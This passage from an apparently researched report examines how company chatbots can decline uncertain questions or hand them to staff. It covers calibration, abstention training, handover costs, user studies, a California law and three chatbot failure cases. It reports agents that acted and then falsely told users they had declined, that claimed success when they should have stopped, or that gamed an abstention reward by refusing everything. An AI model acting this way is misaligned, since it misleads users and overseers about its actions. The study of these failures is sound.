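where δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. It stops when the bound exceeds the target and uses the last cut-off that passed. With δ at 10%, the operator can be 90% confident that the true error rate among displayed answers is no higher than the target.

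The second term is a safety margin that allows for the limited number of graded drafts. It is 8.7 percentage points with 200 drafts and 3.9 with 1,000. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, the operator therefore needs at least 150 graded drafts above the cut-off, even if all of them are correct. For 5%, it needs 600. Kotte also tested more complicated formulas that often need fewer drafts.

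The guarantee covers the average error rate over all displayed answers, not the rate for each kind of question. A chatbot could keep its overall error rate within 5% and still get most questions about cancellation rights wrong if customers rarely asked them.

No guarantee can make up for a model that is wrong too often. Let μ be the model's error rate when it answers everything, and α a lower target. Even a perfect selector, which withholds only false answers, has to withhold at least

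(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all answers. The chatbot in the worked example, with 15% false answers, would have to decline at least 10.5% of questions to reach 5%. On NQ Open, a set of factual questions that Kotte's models got wrong 80% of the time on average, a target of 10% requires them to decline at least 78%. Real scores rank answers imperfectly, so the actual figure is higher.

All of this assumes that the graded questions and the future ones are independent draws from the same distribution, so the graded set has to resemble a random sample of what customers will ask. Where Kotte's tests met this assumption, the guarantee almost always held. In five repetitions with different random splits of the data, the best formula certified 409 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, and only one exceeded its target. But in a single run, the formula could certify only 80 of 716 combinations,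 mostly on the easier tasks.

When Kotte calibrated a cut-off on one dataset and applied it to another, 14 of 16 cases exceeded the 10% target. This was a harsh test, because the models were wrong on at least 40% of the new material. In a milder test, which split each dataset by item order to imitate gradual change, a fixed cut-off still failed in 15 of 25 cases. A rule that adjusted the cut-off as new grades came in failed in only one, but it requires someone to keep grading the answers.

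*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also tunes cut-offs on held-out questions, but it claims no conformal guarantee, partly because the questions may change. Most companies shouldn't claim one either, because a price rise or a network outage changes what customers ask overnight, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

### Training a model to state its confidence

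Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tried to improve the score itself. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, usually gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues also had the model state its confidence q and subtracted a penalty for misjudging it:

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and it is then p². The model therefore does best by giving its most likely answer and reporting its true chance of success. Not every penalty has this property. With a logarithmic one, an honest answer with a 50% chance would earn −0.19 on average, so the model would do better to give an answer it knows to be wrong, with 0% confidence, and earn 0.

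Researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions paired with passages, some of which lacked the necessary evidence. Compared with training for correctness alone, this method reduced calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, with almost the same accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). On six unfamiliar question sets, it reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.21 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.68.

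An average error of 0.21 is still too large for an operator to take a stated 75% at face value without recalibrating. The model also still answers every question, so this training supplies a better score for an external threshold but does not replace the threshold. On the familiar questions, however, the token probabilities of the model trained only for correctness ranked its answers slightly better (0.72 against 0.69), and recalibrating those would have taken much less work. The special training helped on the unfamiliar questions, where the token probabilities reached only 0.60.

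### Rewarding abstention directly

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that 11 frontier models hardly ever abstained when a prompt stated penalties of up to 100 points for errors. They then built the penalty into the training reward, which was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for an error. They used much smaller models for this and trained a separate one for each penalty.

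The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model on difficult mathematics problems. The last three columns give scores in points per 100 questions, using the report's usual scoring.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 | Score at L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | 54 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 81 | 69 | 25 |
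| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60 | 55 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 avoided about five errors for each correct answer lost. Raising the penalty to 10 avoided another 3.5 errors per 100 questions but lost almost 25 more correct answers. That increase is worthwhile only for a company that considers an error at least seven times as bad as a correct answer is good.

On logic puzzles, training with penalties of 1 to 5 cut errors from about 15% to below 2%, and the models declined far more of the hard puzzles than the easy ones. At a penalty of 20, the model declined every puzzle. The models trained with penalties also scored better than one that was trained to state its confidence and had a cut-off applied afterwards, especially at high penalties. An external threshold is therefore not always the better choice for a company that can train its model.

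Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model to adjust to a penalty stated in the prompt. It became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose, and did not match the separately trained models. A company that wanted one threshold for opening hours and another for cancellation rights would need two models. Moon cites a similar result by another group, whose model remained insensitive to the threshold in its prompt after reinforcement learning.

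The reward for abstaining is hard to set. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, gave 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an error and a varying amount for "I don't know". When "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model cut its wrong answers to medical exam questions from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its correct answers also fell from 67.5% to 48.0%, a loss of about one correct answer for each error avoided.

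At the same reward, a Granite model with 2 billion parameters declined every question. By default it got 47% right, so answering everything would have lost points on average, while always declining earned 0.3 points per question. The model could collect that reward without learning which questions it could answer. On open-ended mathematics, the model almost never said "I don't know" before training, so the training had no abstentions to reward, and none appeared. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but these two failures are too large to be chance.

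Showing a model examples of abstention before the reinforcement learning avoided the second problem. Its error rate on the mathematics questions fell from 54% to 26%, but its share of correct answers also fell, by 11 percentage points.

### Training that one line can undo

Examples alone can also teach a model to decline too much. Li, Tang and Yang (2024), in *Know the Unknown*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to recognise passages that lack the answer. It then handled 84.4% of unanswerable questions correctly, up from 58.3%, but its accuracy on answerable ones dropped from 79.3% to 52.4%. A further round of training, on following every instruction in a prompt, raised accuracy to 79.7% on answerable questions and 93.0% on unanswerable ones. But when the model had to answer before judging the passage, it recognised only 66.0% of the unanswerable questions, fewer than before the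 extra round.

Moon's fine-tuning experiment shows that trained caution can depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Moon trained OLMo 3 to answer only when its recalibrated P(True) was above the threshold in the prompt, which was 50% or 90% in the training examples. The resulting model was cautious, answering 31% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 4% at 60% and 1% at 75%. But at 30%, which was not in the training examples, it answered only 17%, although a lower threshold calls for more answers.

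Moon then added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question. At the 75% threshold, this raised the share of questions the trained model answered from 1% to between 93% and 94%. The same line had already raised the untrained model's share from 38% to 97%, so the training had failed to remove an existing weakness. A later version, trained on four thresholds instead of two, answered steadily fewer questions as the threshold rose, including at thresholds not used in training, but it also answered 93% of the questions when the brevity line was added. Instructions to be brief are common in customer service, and a company could add one without suspecting that it affects how often the chatbot declines to answer.

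On this model, the external threshold also scored higher than the fine-tuned version at 50%, 60% and 75%. Moon fine-tuned a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, and got better results at 75%, but did this only once and on fewer questions. The experiments therefore don't rule out that training can teach a model to follow a threshold.

### What finished models suggest

For frontier models, the evidence comes mostly from comparing finished products, which differ in much more than their training to abstain. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA comparison, GPT-5-mini avoided about 12 errors for each correct answer it lost relative to o4-mini, a better ratio than in any of the controlled training experiments above. If training caused most of the difference, large developers can teach abstention far more efficiently than the small experiments suggest. But one sentence telling GPT-5-mini to guess removed almost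 all of its caution, much as the line asking for brevity did in Moon's models.

A company that rents a model can't change how the developer trained it, but it can choose between a cautious model, such as Gemini 4 Carbon, and one that guesses more readily, such as Claude Fable 5.2. A comparison is informative only if each model runs with the company's complete system prompt, including any instruction to keep replies short.

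## What happens when the chatbot declines or hands over to a person?

When a chatbot declines a question, an employee can often answer it. But the employee's time costs money and the customer may have to wait, so a company that hands over too many questions can lose more than it saves by avoiding errors. In a large field experiment at Alibaba, employees did well when they took over after the chatbot's technical failures, but badly once the customer was frustrated. There is much less evidence on how many false answers handovers prevent in real customer service.

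### What can trigger a handover

| Trigger | Example | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The draft's score is below the cut-off | Errors that the model repeats confidently | Extra model calls, correct answers withheld |
| Missing evidence | The search finds no page on the subject | Errors based on an outdated or unsuitable page | Questions the model could have answered anyway |
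| Topic | Any question about cancellation rights | False answers on other topics | All the correct answers on that topic |
| Customer's request | "Can I talk to someone?" | Customers who believe a false answer | Staff time on questions the chatbot could handle |
| Frustration | The customer complains or repeats the question | Calm customers who believe a false answer | Employees take over late, in a bad atmosphere |

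Low confidence and missing evidence don't work as triggers when the software misjudges them. In the outlet-sale example, the returns page seems to settle the question, so neither trigger would stop the false refund promise. A rule that sends every refund claim on outlet goods to staff would catch the error, because the software only has to recognise the topic. It will sometimes get the topic wrong, but these mistakes have little to do with whether the drafted answer is true, so it will seldom misread the topic and draft a false answer at the same time.

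Topic rules block right and wrong answers alike, so they lose many correct answers. If the chatbot gets 85% of refund questions right, a rule that covers all of them blocks 85 correct answers for every 15 false ones. By comparison, the refusal instruction in the worked example blocked 110 correct answers and 90 false ones.

A chatbot that hands over when a customer asks for a person or shows frustration misses customers who believe a false answer, because they do neither. OpenAI's sample escalation rule has the same gap.

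Companies can combine these triggers. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed customer-service system in which a model chooses between answering, asking for clarification and handing over. Ordinary program code limits the number of clarifying questions and enforces the handover rules, so those rules apply whatever the model writes.

### What a handover may cost

The worked example treated an abstention as worth zero. Suppose each of the 200 declined questions now goes to an employee, at a net cost of h points, where a correct answer from the chatbot is worth 1 point. The net cost is the staff time and the customer's waiting, minus whatever the employee's answer is worth. At L = 3, the score is

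740 − 3 × 60 − 200h = 560 − 200h.

Without the instruction, the chatbot scored 400. Handing over is therefore better only if h is below 0.8, or four-fifths of the value of a correct answer. The same limit applies when the chatbot declines and no employee can take over. In that case, h is the loss from leaving the customer without an answer.

Accurate staff make this condition much easier to meet. If they answer all 200 questions correctly, each answer earns one point, and the condition holds as long as the time and waiting subtract no more than 1.8 points per handover. If they get 10% wrong, with the same penalty as the chatbot, the limit falls to 1.4 points.

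The best threshold also changes with h. The chatbot should answer when its probability of being right is above (L − h) / (1 + L). At L = 3, a handover with a net loss of 0.5 (h = 0.5) gives the 62.5% threshold mentioned earlier, and one with a net benefit of 0.5 (h = −0.5) raises it to 87.5%.

A company may be justified in handing over every question on a topic with a high L. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 questions concern cancellation rights, the chatbot gets 85 of them right, and a mistake does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Letting the chatbot answer scores 85 − 135 = −50, so handing over all 100 is better if h is below 0.5. For 100 questions about opening hours, where L = 1, the same accuracy scores 85 − 15 = +70, so the company should hand them over only if doing so brings a net benefit of more than 70.

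This arithmetic leaves out the queue, which can change the answer within an hour. Suppose the 200 handovers arrive at random over a ten-hour day, or 20 an hour, and each takes an employee seven and a half minutes on average. Three employees can handle 24 an hour, but because customers arrive unevenly, their average wait would still be about 11 minutes, according to the Erlang C formula, a standard tool for staffing call centres. If the company makes its chatbot slightly more cautious and it hands over 220 questions, the average wait rises to about 25 minutes. A fourth employee would cut the wait for the original 200 to less than two minutes.

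Extra handovers lengthen the wait for everyone in the queue. Going from 200 to 220 handovers adds roughly 3,500 minutes of waiting across all customers, or almost three hours for each additional handover. A company that counts only the employee's seven and a half minutes will badly underestimate h when its staff are busy. Software outside the model could adjust the cut-off to the length of the queue, which a fixed percentage in the system prompt can't do.

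### Do models hand over when they should?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested this decision on eight models. Their rule is the threshold formula in another form. If a handover costs c and an error costs w, and a correct automated decision costs nothing, the model should escalate when its probability of being right is below

1 − c / w.

An error that costs four times as much as a handover therefore gives a threshold of 75%.

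The tasks were yes-or-no predictions of recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest would keep a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. The prompt included how often a simple rule was right in cases of that kind. The model made its prediction, then chose in the next turn whether to act on it or escalate.

All the models escalated less when the supplied accuracy was higher, but the accuracy at which they escalated half of their cases varied widely. This threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini, 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, and 56% and 81% for the two Qwen models. Llama 3.3 70B escalated so often that its fitted threshold was above 100%. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold, so a company that replaces one model with another could get many times more handovers, or almost none, with the same prompt.

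DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the statistic and compared the new escalation rates with the old ones to find out what the models' behavior implied about their own accuracy. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, the models behaved as if they were more accurate than they were.

The prompt had not mentioned costs until the next test, which told the model in an added sentence that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. The test also varied how much the model reasoned. The table shows the share of decisions that matched the 75% rule.

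| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost stated, minimal or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

This result is better than the RiskEval experiments would suggest, where stating penalties hardly changed how often models abstained. The difference is probably because the prompt gave the model's accuracy, so the model didn't have to estimate it. Fine-tuning results support this explanation. After training on worked examples of the calculation, Qwen3.5-9B followed the rule almost perfectly, even on a type of task it had not seen. When the researchers removed the statistic, its adherence fell to about 84% and it made up accuracy figures. A support chatbot rarely has a reliable statistic for the question it is answering. The recalibrated scores from an external threshold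 could supply one, but software that has the score can apply the rule itself.

AgentAbstain, in which Liu and colleagues gave 17 models pairs of tasks differing in one detail, is closer to the work of a support chatbot that can change bookings or accounts. The test counts refusals and clarifying questions but has no option to transfer the customer to a person. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but stopped correctly on only 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at stopping (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

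In 19.7% of the runs where the model should have stopped, it carried on and reported success. In another 17.8%, it did not take the critical action but never told the user that anything was wrong. Software that waits for a refusal before calling an employee would miss these cases. In the remaining failures, 2.6% of runs, the model took the action and then told the user that it had declined. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten of the relevant runs on tasks that change records.

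The models were also not noticeably more careful when an action would change records. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of such tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only involved requests for information. When the problem emerged during the task, 74% of the failures occurred after the model had received the warning sign from one of its tools. This is a strong argument for leaving some handovers to fixed rules. For example, the software could block any refund above a certain amount until an employee approves it.

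Some benchmarks simulate whole customer-service conversations and let the model transfer the customer to a person. Unnecessary transfers seem to account for few of the failures. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), only one of GPT-5-mini's 11 failures on τ²-bench was a premature transfer. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which simulates customers with realistic emotions, groups unjustified transfers with policy breaches and other faults in handling the customer. The whole group made up 4% to 10% of errors, depending on the domain. Most failures came from misreading the request or carrying out the procedure wrongly.

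These numbers give little information about the opposite fault, in which the model keeps a conversation it should have handed to a person. High scores on such tests are also weak evidence of good judgment. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, an earlier benchmark of this type. In many of those tasks, the right outcome was to deny a request and leave the database unchanged, and the grading did not check whether the agent had explained the denial to the customer.

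### Handovers in a working service

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment that Alibaba ran in August 2024 on Taobao, its online marketplace. The experiment covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise a chatbot on standardised problems while still handling other chats themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats without the chatbot.

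On the standardised problems, the chatbot shortened chats by 16.8% but lowered customers' ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same issue within seven days, which was 43% across the whole sample, did not change significantly. Ratings rose by 0.09 points for the chats that the supervising workers handled entirely themselves, apparently because the workers had more attention to spare. Across all chats, service became 3.2% faster with no significant change in quality.

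Of the 11,069 chats the chatbot handled under supervision, 65% ended up with an employee. That is far more than the 20% to 30% implied by Anthropic's guideline, but this was an early system, and current models would probably need less help. The table compares each type of handover with similar chats that the other group of workers handled from start to finish.

| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contact within 7 days | Rating (1–5) |
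|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem beyond the chatbot | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected frustration | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Employee stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No handover | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

A handover for technical reasons worked about as well as having an employee from the start, though the chat was longer. Handovers triggered by frustration went badly. They tended to come late in the conversation, and the employees who took over replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other handovers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the employees saw little chance of rescuing these chats.

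The comparison probably exaggerates the damage, however. Alibaba assigned workers to the two groups at random, but it did not randomize which customers became frustrated. The second row contains only chats with customers who were already unhappy, while the matched chats, chosen for similar issues, customers and workers, must include many with customers who stayed calm. Some of the frustrated customers would have given a human a low rating too. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on frustration as the main trigger.

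The last row is the most relevant to hallucination. Customers served only by the chatbot came back about as often as those served by people, but gave much lower ratings. The researchers attribute the lower ratings to the chatbot's style of communication. Undetected false answers could also lower ratings, but the experiment did not measure factual errors, so it can't show whether handovers prevented any.

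Companies' own figures are more favourable. Reviewers of the system that Wu and colleagues describe judged 89.5% of its sampled conversations accurate after launch, compared with 79.0% for the older system, which relied on retrieval alone. The whole workflow had changed, so this difference doesn't show that the handover rules improved accuracy. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a chatbot that questions customers and routes them to the right team. In the developers' own evaluation, its precision and recall for handovers were above 90%, meaning that more than 90% of its handovers were appropriate and it made more than 90% of those it should have made.

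Independent field evidence is lacking on whether handovers reduce the number of false answers that reach customers, which matters most to a company worried about hallucination. The Alibaba experiment comes closest, but one of its authors works for Alibaba, and neither it nor the two company reports count false answers with and without handovers.

### How people respond to refusals and hedges

People like refusals even less than false answers, at least while they don't know which answers are false. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 American adults 18 questions each, with prepared replies that appeared on screen as if an AI system were typing them. Equal numbers of replies were correct and false. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the 18 were refusals, with or without a reason. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply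 from 1 to 5.

In every group that saw refusals, participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false answers and least satisfied with refusals. They rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones on a five-point scale, so the false answers did not fully fool them. They seem to have valued getting an answer at all. This lends some support to the idea that human raters teach models to guess.

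Giving a reason for a refusal helped when refusals were rare. When two of the 18 replies were refusals, adding that the system had found too little information, or conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been due to chance. A company can add such a reason cheaply, but it should make sure the reason is true, since a model can produce a plausible one whatever the search returned.

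Participants rated the accuracy of the answers the chatbot did give the same whether or not it sometimes declined to answer. Overall ratings of the chatbot, which included trust and the intention to use it again, were also about the same in all five groups. The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, who preferred, by 0.41 points, the chatbot that never refused.

These participants had nothing at stake and did not find out during the test which answers were false. A customer who misses a refund because of a false answer will discover the error and may then wish the chatbot had declined. The study therefore describes the customer's first reaction, as does a rating at the end of a chat. A company that tunes its chatbot on such ratings would push it towards guessing.

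A chatbot can also answer with a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it may be 30 days". According to Nahar and colleagues, a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges like this one reduced people's confidence in a language model and their reliance on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of the time after "It's most likely". They relied on it 68% of the time after "I would answer it's", which has no real hedge.

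A strong hedge therefore works almost like a refusal, while "most likely" may reassure people more than a plain answer does. An operator who allows hedged answers has to control the wording closely. If the chatbot is 60% sure of a refund deadline and says "It's most likely 30 days", most customers will act on it.

It is harder to establish what customers do after a refusal. They may rephrase the question until the chatbot answers, call the company, give up, or ask a general-purpose chatbot that doesn't have the company's terms. Nahar and colleagues did not give participants any of these options. The Alibaba data cover repeat contacts after whole conversations, most of which were with employees, rather than after individual refusals.

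In the worked example, the gain from refusing depends on what customers do next. The chatbot would have been right on 55% of the 200 questions it declined. If a customer takes one of them to another source that is also right 55% of the time, the average result at L = 3 is 0.55 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.8 points. If all 200 customers did this, the refusal instruction would gain nothing overall, because the 90 errors would still happen elsewhere. If a quarter of them did, the gain would shrink from 160 points to 120. The company might still prefer this, since the false statements would no longer be its own, but those customers would be no better off. Offering an employee, a telephone number or a link to the right page along with the refusal gives customers less reason to go elsewhere.

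### California's rule on reaching a person

California has made part of this a legal duty for large companies through Assembly Bill 1609, which its governor signed on 28 September 2026. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), sets no start date, so the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 under the state's usual rule.

The law covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual US revenue and protects customers whose account address is in California. During regular business hours, these companies must give customers a simple way to ask for a human wherever they offer customer service, including in a chatbot. They must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or offer a specific appointment within one business day. Once the customer is connected, they must try to keep any single wait to 15 minutes and the total to an hour. They also may not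 present a chatbot as a human.

A company that misses the 15-minute target can still meet the good-faith standard if it uses commercially reasonable measures designed to comply. The time limit doesn't apply to email, web forms or voicemail, and companies don't have to open a telephone line if they had none on 1 January 2027. The law exempts business-to-business lines, consumer reporting agencies, most hospital communications, and telephone and water services that comply with the state's existing rules for utilities. Its definition of services excludes those with a free option. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

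Supporters, led by a communications workers' union, argued that customers get stuck with chatbots that can't solve their problem. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites a company's own survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Only 16% of that group would wait at least 11 minutes, so even a company that meets the 15-minute limit may lose many of them. An opposing coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce warned in a letter on an earlier draft that rigid time limits could push employees to put speed before care (CalChamber, 2026).

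The rule makes a cautious chatbot more expensive for a company near the limit of its staffing. The duty begins when a customer asks for a person, and many customers will ask right after a refusal. In the queue described above, three employees keep the average wait at 11 minutes, but about a quarter of customers wait longer than 15 minutes. With four employees, fewer than 2% wait that long.

Because the law depends on that request, it does little about hallucination itself. It doesn't require a chatbot to hand over to a person when its confidence is low or its answer is false. An existing California law requires food delivery platforms to let customers reach a person promptly if the automated system can't resolve the issue, Restaurant Dive reported. But a customer who has received a confident false answer may believe the issue is resolved, and so may the company.

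## Would these measures have prevented the known failures of company chatbots?

Three well-documented failures occurred at an airline, a software company and a cosmetic clinic. An instruction to decline when unsure might well have helped at the software company. It would have been less likely to help at the clinic, and the airline's chatbot may not have used a language model at all. The public accounts include neither the system prompts nor the logs, so any explanation of why these chatbots failed is an inference.

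### Air Canada's refund window

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but the airline did not accept claims after the trip. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the lower fare within a week, but Air Canada refused.

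An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Deneys, a law firm, said the chatbot no longer appeared on the airline's website.

Air Canada's documents contained the right answer, and the chatbot's reply linked to the page that gave it. There is no sign that a model had low confidence in the reply, and the chatbot may not have used a model at all. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, when many company chatbots chose from replies that staff had written. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) presents the case as an AI hallucination, but the tribunal made no such finding.

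If the reply came from a script, a refusal instruction could not have changed it, and the script itself needed correcting. If a language model wrote the reply, software that compared the draft with the linked page could have found the contradiction between them.

Sending all questions about bereavement fares to staff would also have stopped the reply, though it might not have given Moffatt the right information. Moffatt phoned an Air Canada employee the same day to ask how large the discount was. The employee quoted a fare of about $380 per flight, and there is no evidence that they discussed claiming the discount after travel.

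### Cursor's one-device rule

In April 2025, users of Cursor, a coding assistant made by Anysphere, were logged out when they switched devices. One of them asked customer support about it. eWeek reported that an emailed reply signed "Sam" said Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

Cursor had no such rule. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes a statement by co-founder Michael Truell, who apologised for "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and wrote that customers could use several machines. The logouts apparently came from a timing bug that created unwanted sessions on slow connections. Fortune mentions reports of cancelled subscriptions, while eWeek writes that some users threatened to cancel, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

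The company was still investigating the logouts when Truell apologised, so its documents were very unlikely to have explained them. The chatbot should have said it didn't know the cause and passed the question to an employee, as a good refusal instruction would require. But models often fail to follow such instructions, as the Minecraft test by Thakur and colleagues showed.

The chatbot may also have found something that looked like an answer. In his statement, Truell mentioned a recent change to improve session security. If the chatbot's search had returned a note about that change, the model could have turned it into a "security feature" that limited customers to one device. Refusal instructions work much less well when the retrieved text resembles an answer but isn't one.

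No public evidence shows whether the model was unsure. Comparing several drafts would have exposed the invented one-device limit only if the drafts gave different explanations, and that rule is common enough that a model could invent it repeatedly. Because support replied by email, the company could have run such checks, or had an employee read the draft, without keeping a customer waiting in a live chat.

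The company did not give up on automation after the incident. Truell said that an AI system handled 80% of support tickets from Cursor's own employees (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). That figure doesn't measure how accurate the AI replies to customers are.

### A clinic's invented specialist titles

Aesthetify, a German company that offers cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot on its website that answered questions and booked appointments. Its two managing directors are doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. On 3 April 2025, the chatbot gave these answers about them:

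| Question | Chatbot's answer |
|---|---|
| Are Rick and Nick specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery? | Yes |
| Which specialist title do the two have? | Specialists in aesthetic medicine |
| Are Rick and Nick specialists? | Yes, specialists in aesthetic treatments |

A specialist in Germany has completed recognised further training and passed an examination. Neither director had done so, and the last two titles don't exist. A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sued the company and has published the May 2026 judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm. The case involved no harmed patient, and none was needed, because German law forbids misleading statements that could influence a consumer's decision.

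After a warning letter from the association, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off and had it revised. The revision added a prompt instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained "Facharzt", the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that removed the word from replies. The company admitted the error but refused to sign a binding promise not to repeat it. The court prohibited the three statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and ordered the company to pay the €260 cost of the warning letter.

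The company's website had never described the directors as specialists, and its profiles of them were correct. Aesthetify said its contractor had built the chatbot using only the company's own texts, but the association could not verify this. At some point, however, the website had advertised the specialist titles of other doctors at the clinic. The chatbot may have found those titles and applied them to the directors.

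This is the only case of the three with a visible hint of uncertainty, because the chatbot gave three different titles. This was not a proper consistency check, since the questions also differed and the first one supplied the title. Asking for the title several times might have produced conflicting answers. For the yes-or-no questions, such a check could easily have missed the error, since the chatbot confirmed both times that the two were specialists.

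### Which measures could have stopped the replies?

These assessments are inferences from the public facts.

| Measure | Air Canada | Cursor | Aesthetify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to decline when unsure | No effect on a scripted reply, otherwise uncertain | Plausible | Uncertain |
| Comparing several answers | Unlikely | Only if the explanations varied | Perhaps for the title |
| Checking the draft against company documents | Likely, if the check used the linked page | Likely | Likely, unless it confused the doctors |
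| Sending the topic to staff | Yes | Yes, if the rule covered unexplained faults | Yes |
| Correcting or adding a text | Yes, if the reply came from an outdated script | Perhaps, with a page on using several devices | Perhaps, with a clear statement of the directors' qualifications |

None of these companies has published how confident its chatbot was in its replies, so there is no basis for saying that a stated threshold of 75% or even 95% would have stopped any of those replies.

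Aesthetify's repair, a filter that removes the word "Facharzt", is the only measure with a known result. According to the judgment, the chatbot has since been unable to make such statements. But the filter applies no matter who is being described, so the chatbot also can't use the word to confirm a colleague's genuine qualification.

Measures aimed at a topic also require the company to think of the topic beforehand. A clinic can expect questions about its doctors' qualifications, and an airline can expect questions about refunds, but a software company would find it harder to foresee questions about a bug it didn't know it had. A broad refusal instruction or a check of every draft is more useful for such questions, though both are less reliable than a fixed rule.

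### Who is responsible for what a company's chatbot tells customers?

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the website, no different from a static page. Aesthetify argued that its chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could tell what had caused a particular answer. The Hamm court replied that the chatbot was a technical tool under the company's control, as the company had shown by quickly repairing it. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) presents the two decisions as early signs that judges will apply the same standards to chatbots as to static content.

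Neither decision settles the law. The Canadian tribunal's decisions set no precedent. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, know of no reported South African case on the point. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final in June 2026.

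Both companies also argued that customers could have found the correct information elsewhere on the website. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. Aesthetify added that people know AI makes mistakes, but the Hamm court did not find that consumers generally distrust it. In the court's view, many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and the company was unlikely to have installed a chatbot that its customers distrusted.

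These arguments weaken the case for a small notice such as "AI can make mistakes", but neither decision addressed a prominent warning. Aesthetify relied on what the public supposedly knows, while Air Canada relied on contract terms it never gave the tribunal.

### Search summaries and general assistants

A Munich regional court's ruling, LG München I (2026), concerned Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, rather than a company chatbot. Two summaries had linked a publisher to fraudulent business practices, partly by confusing it with other companies. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and held Google liable even though users could follow the links and discover the error. The summaries contained no notice that they might be unreliable, so this case did not test the effect of a prominent warning either. Google could still appeal as of June,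 according to DPA's *German court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case* (2026).

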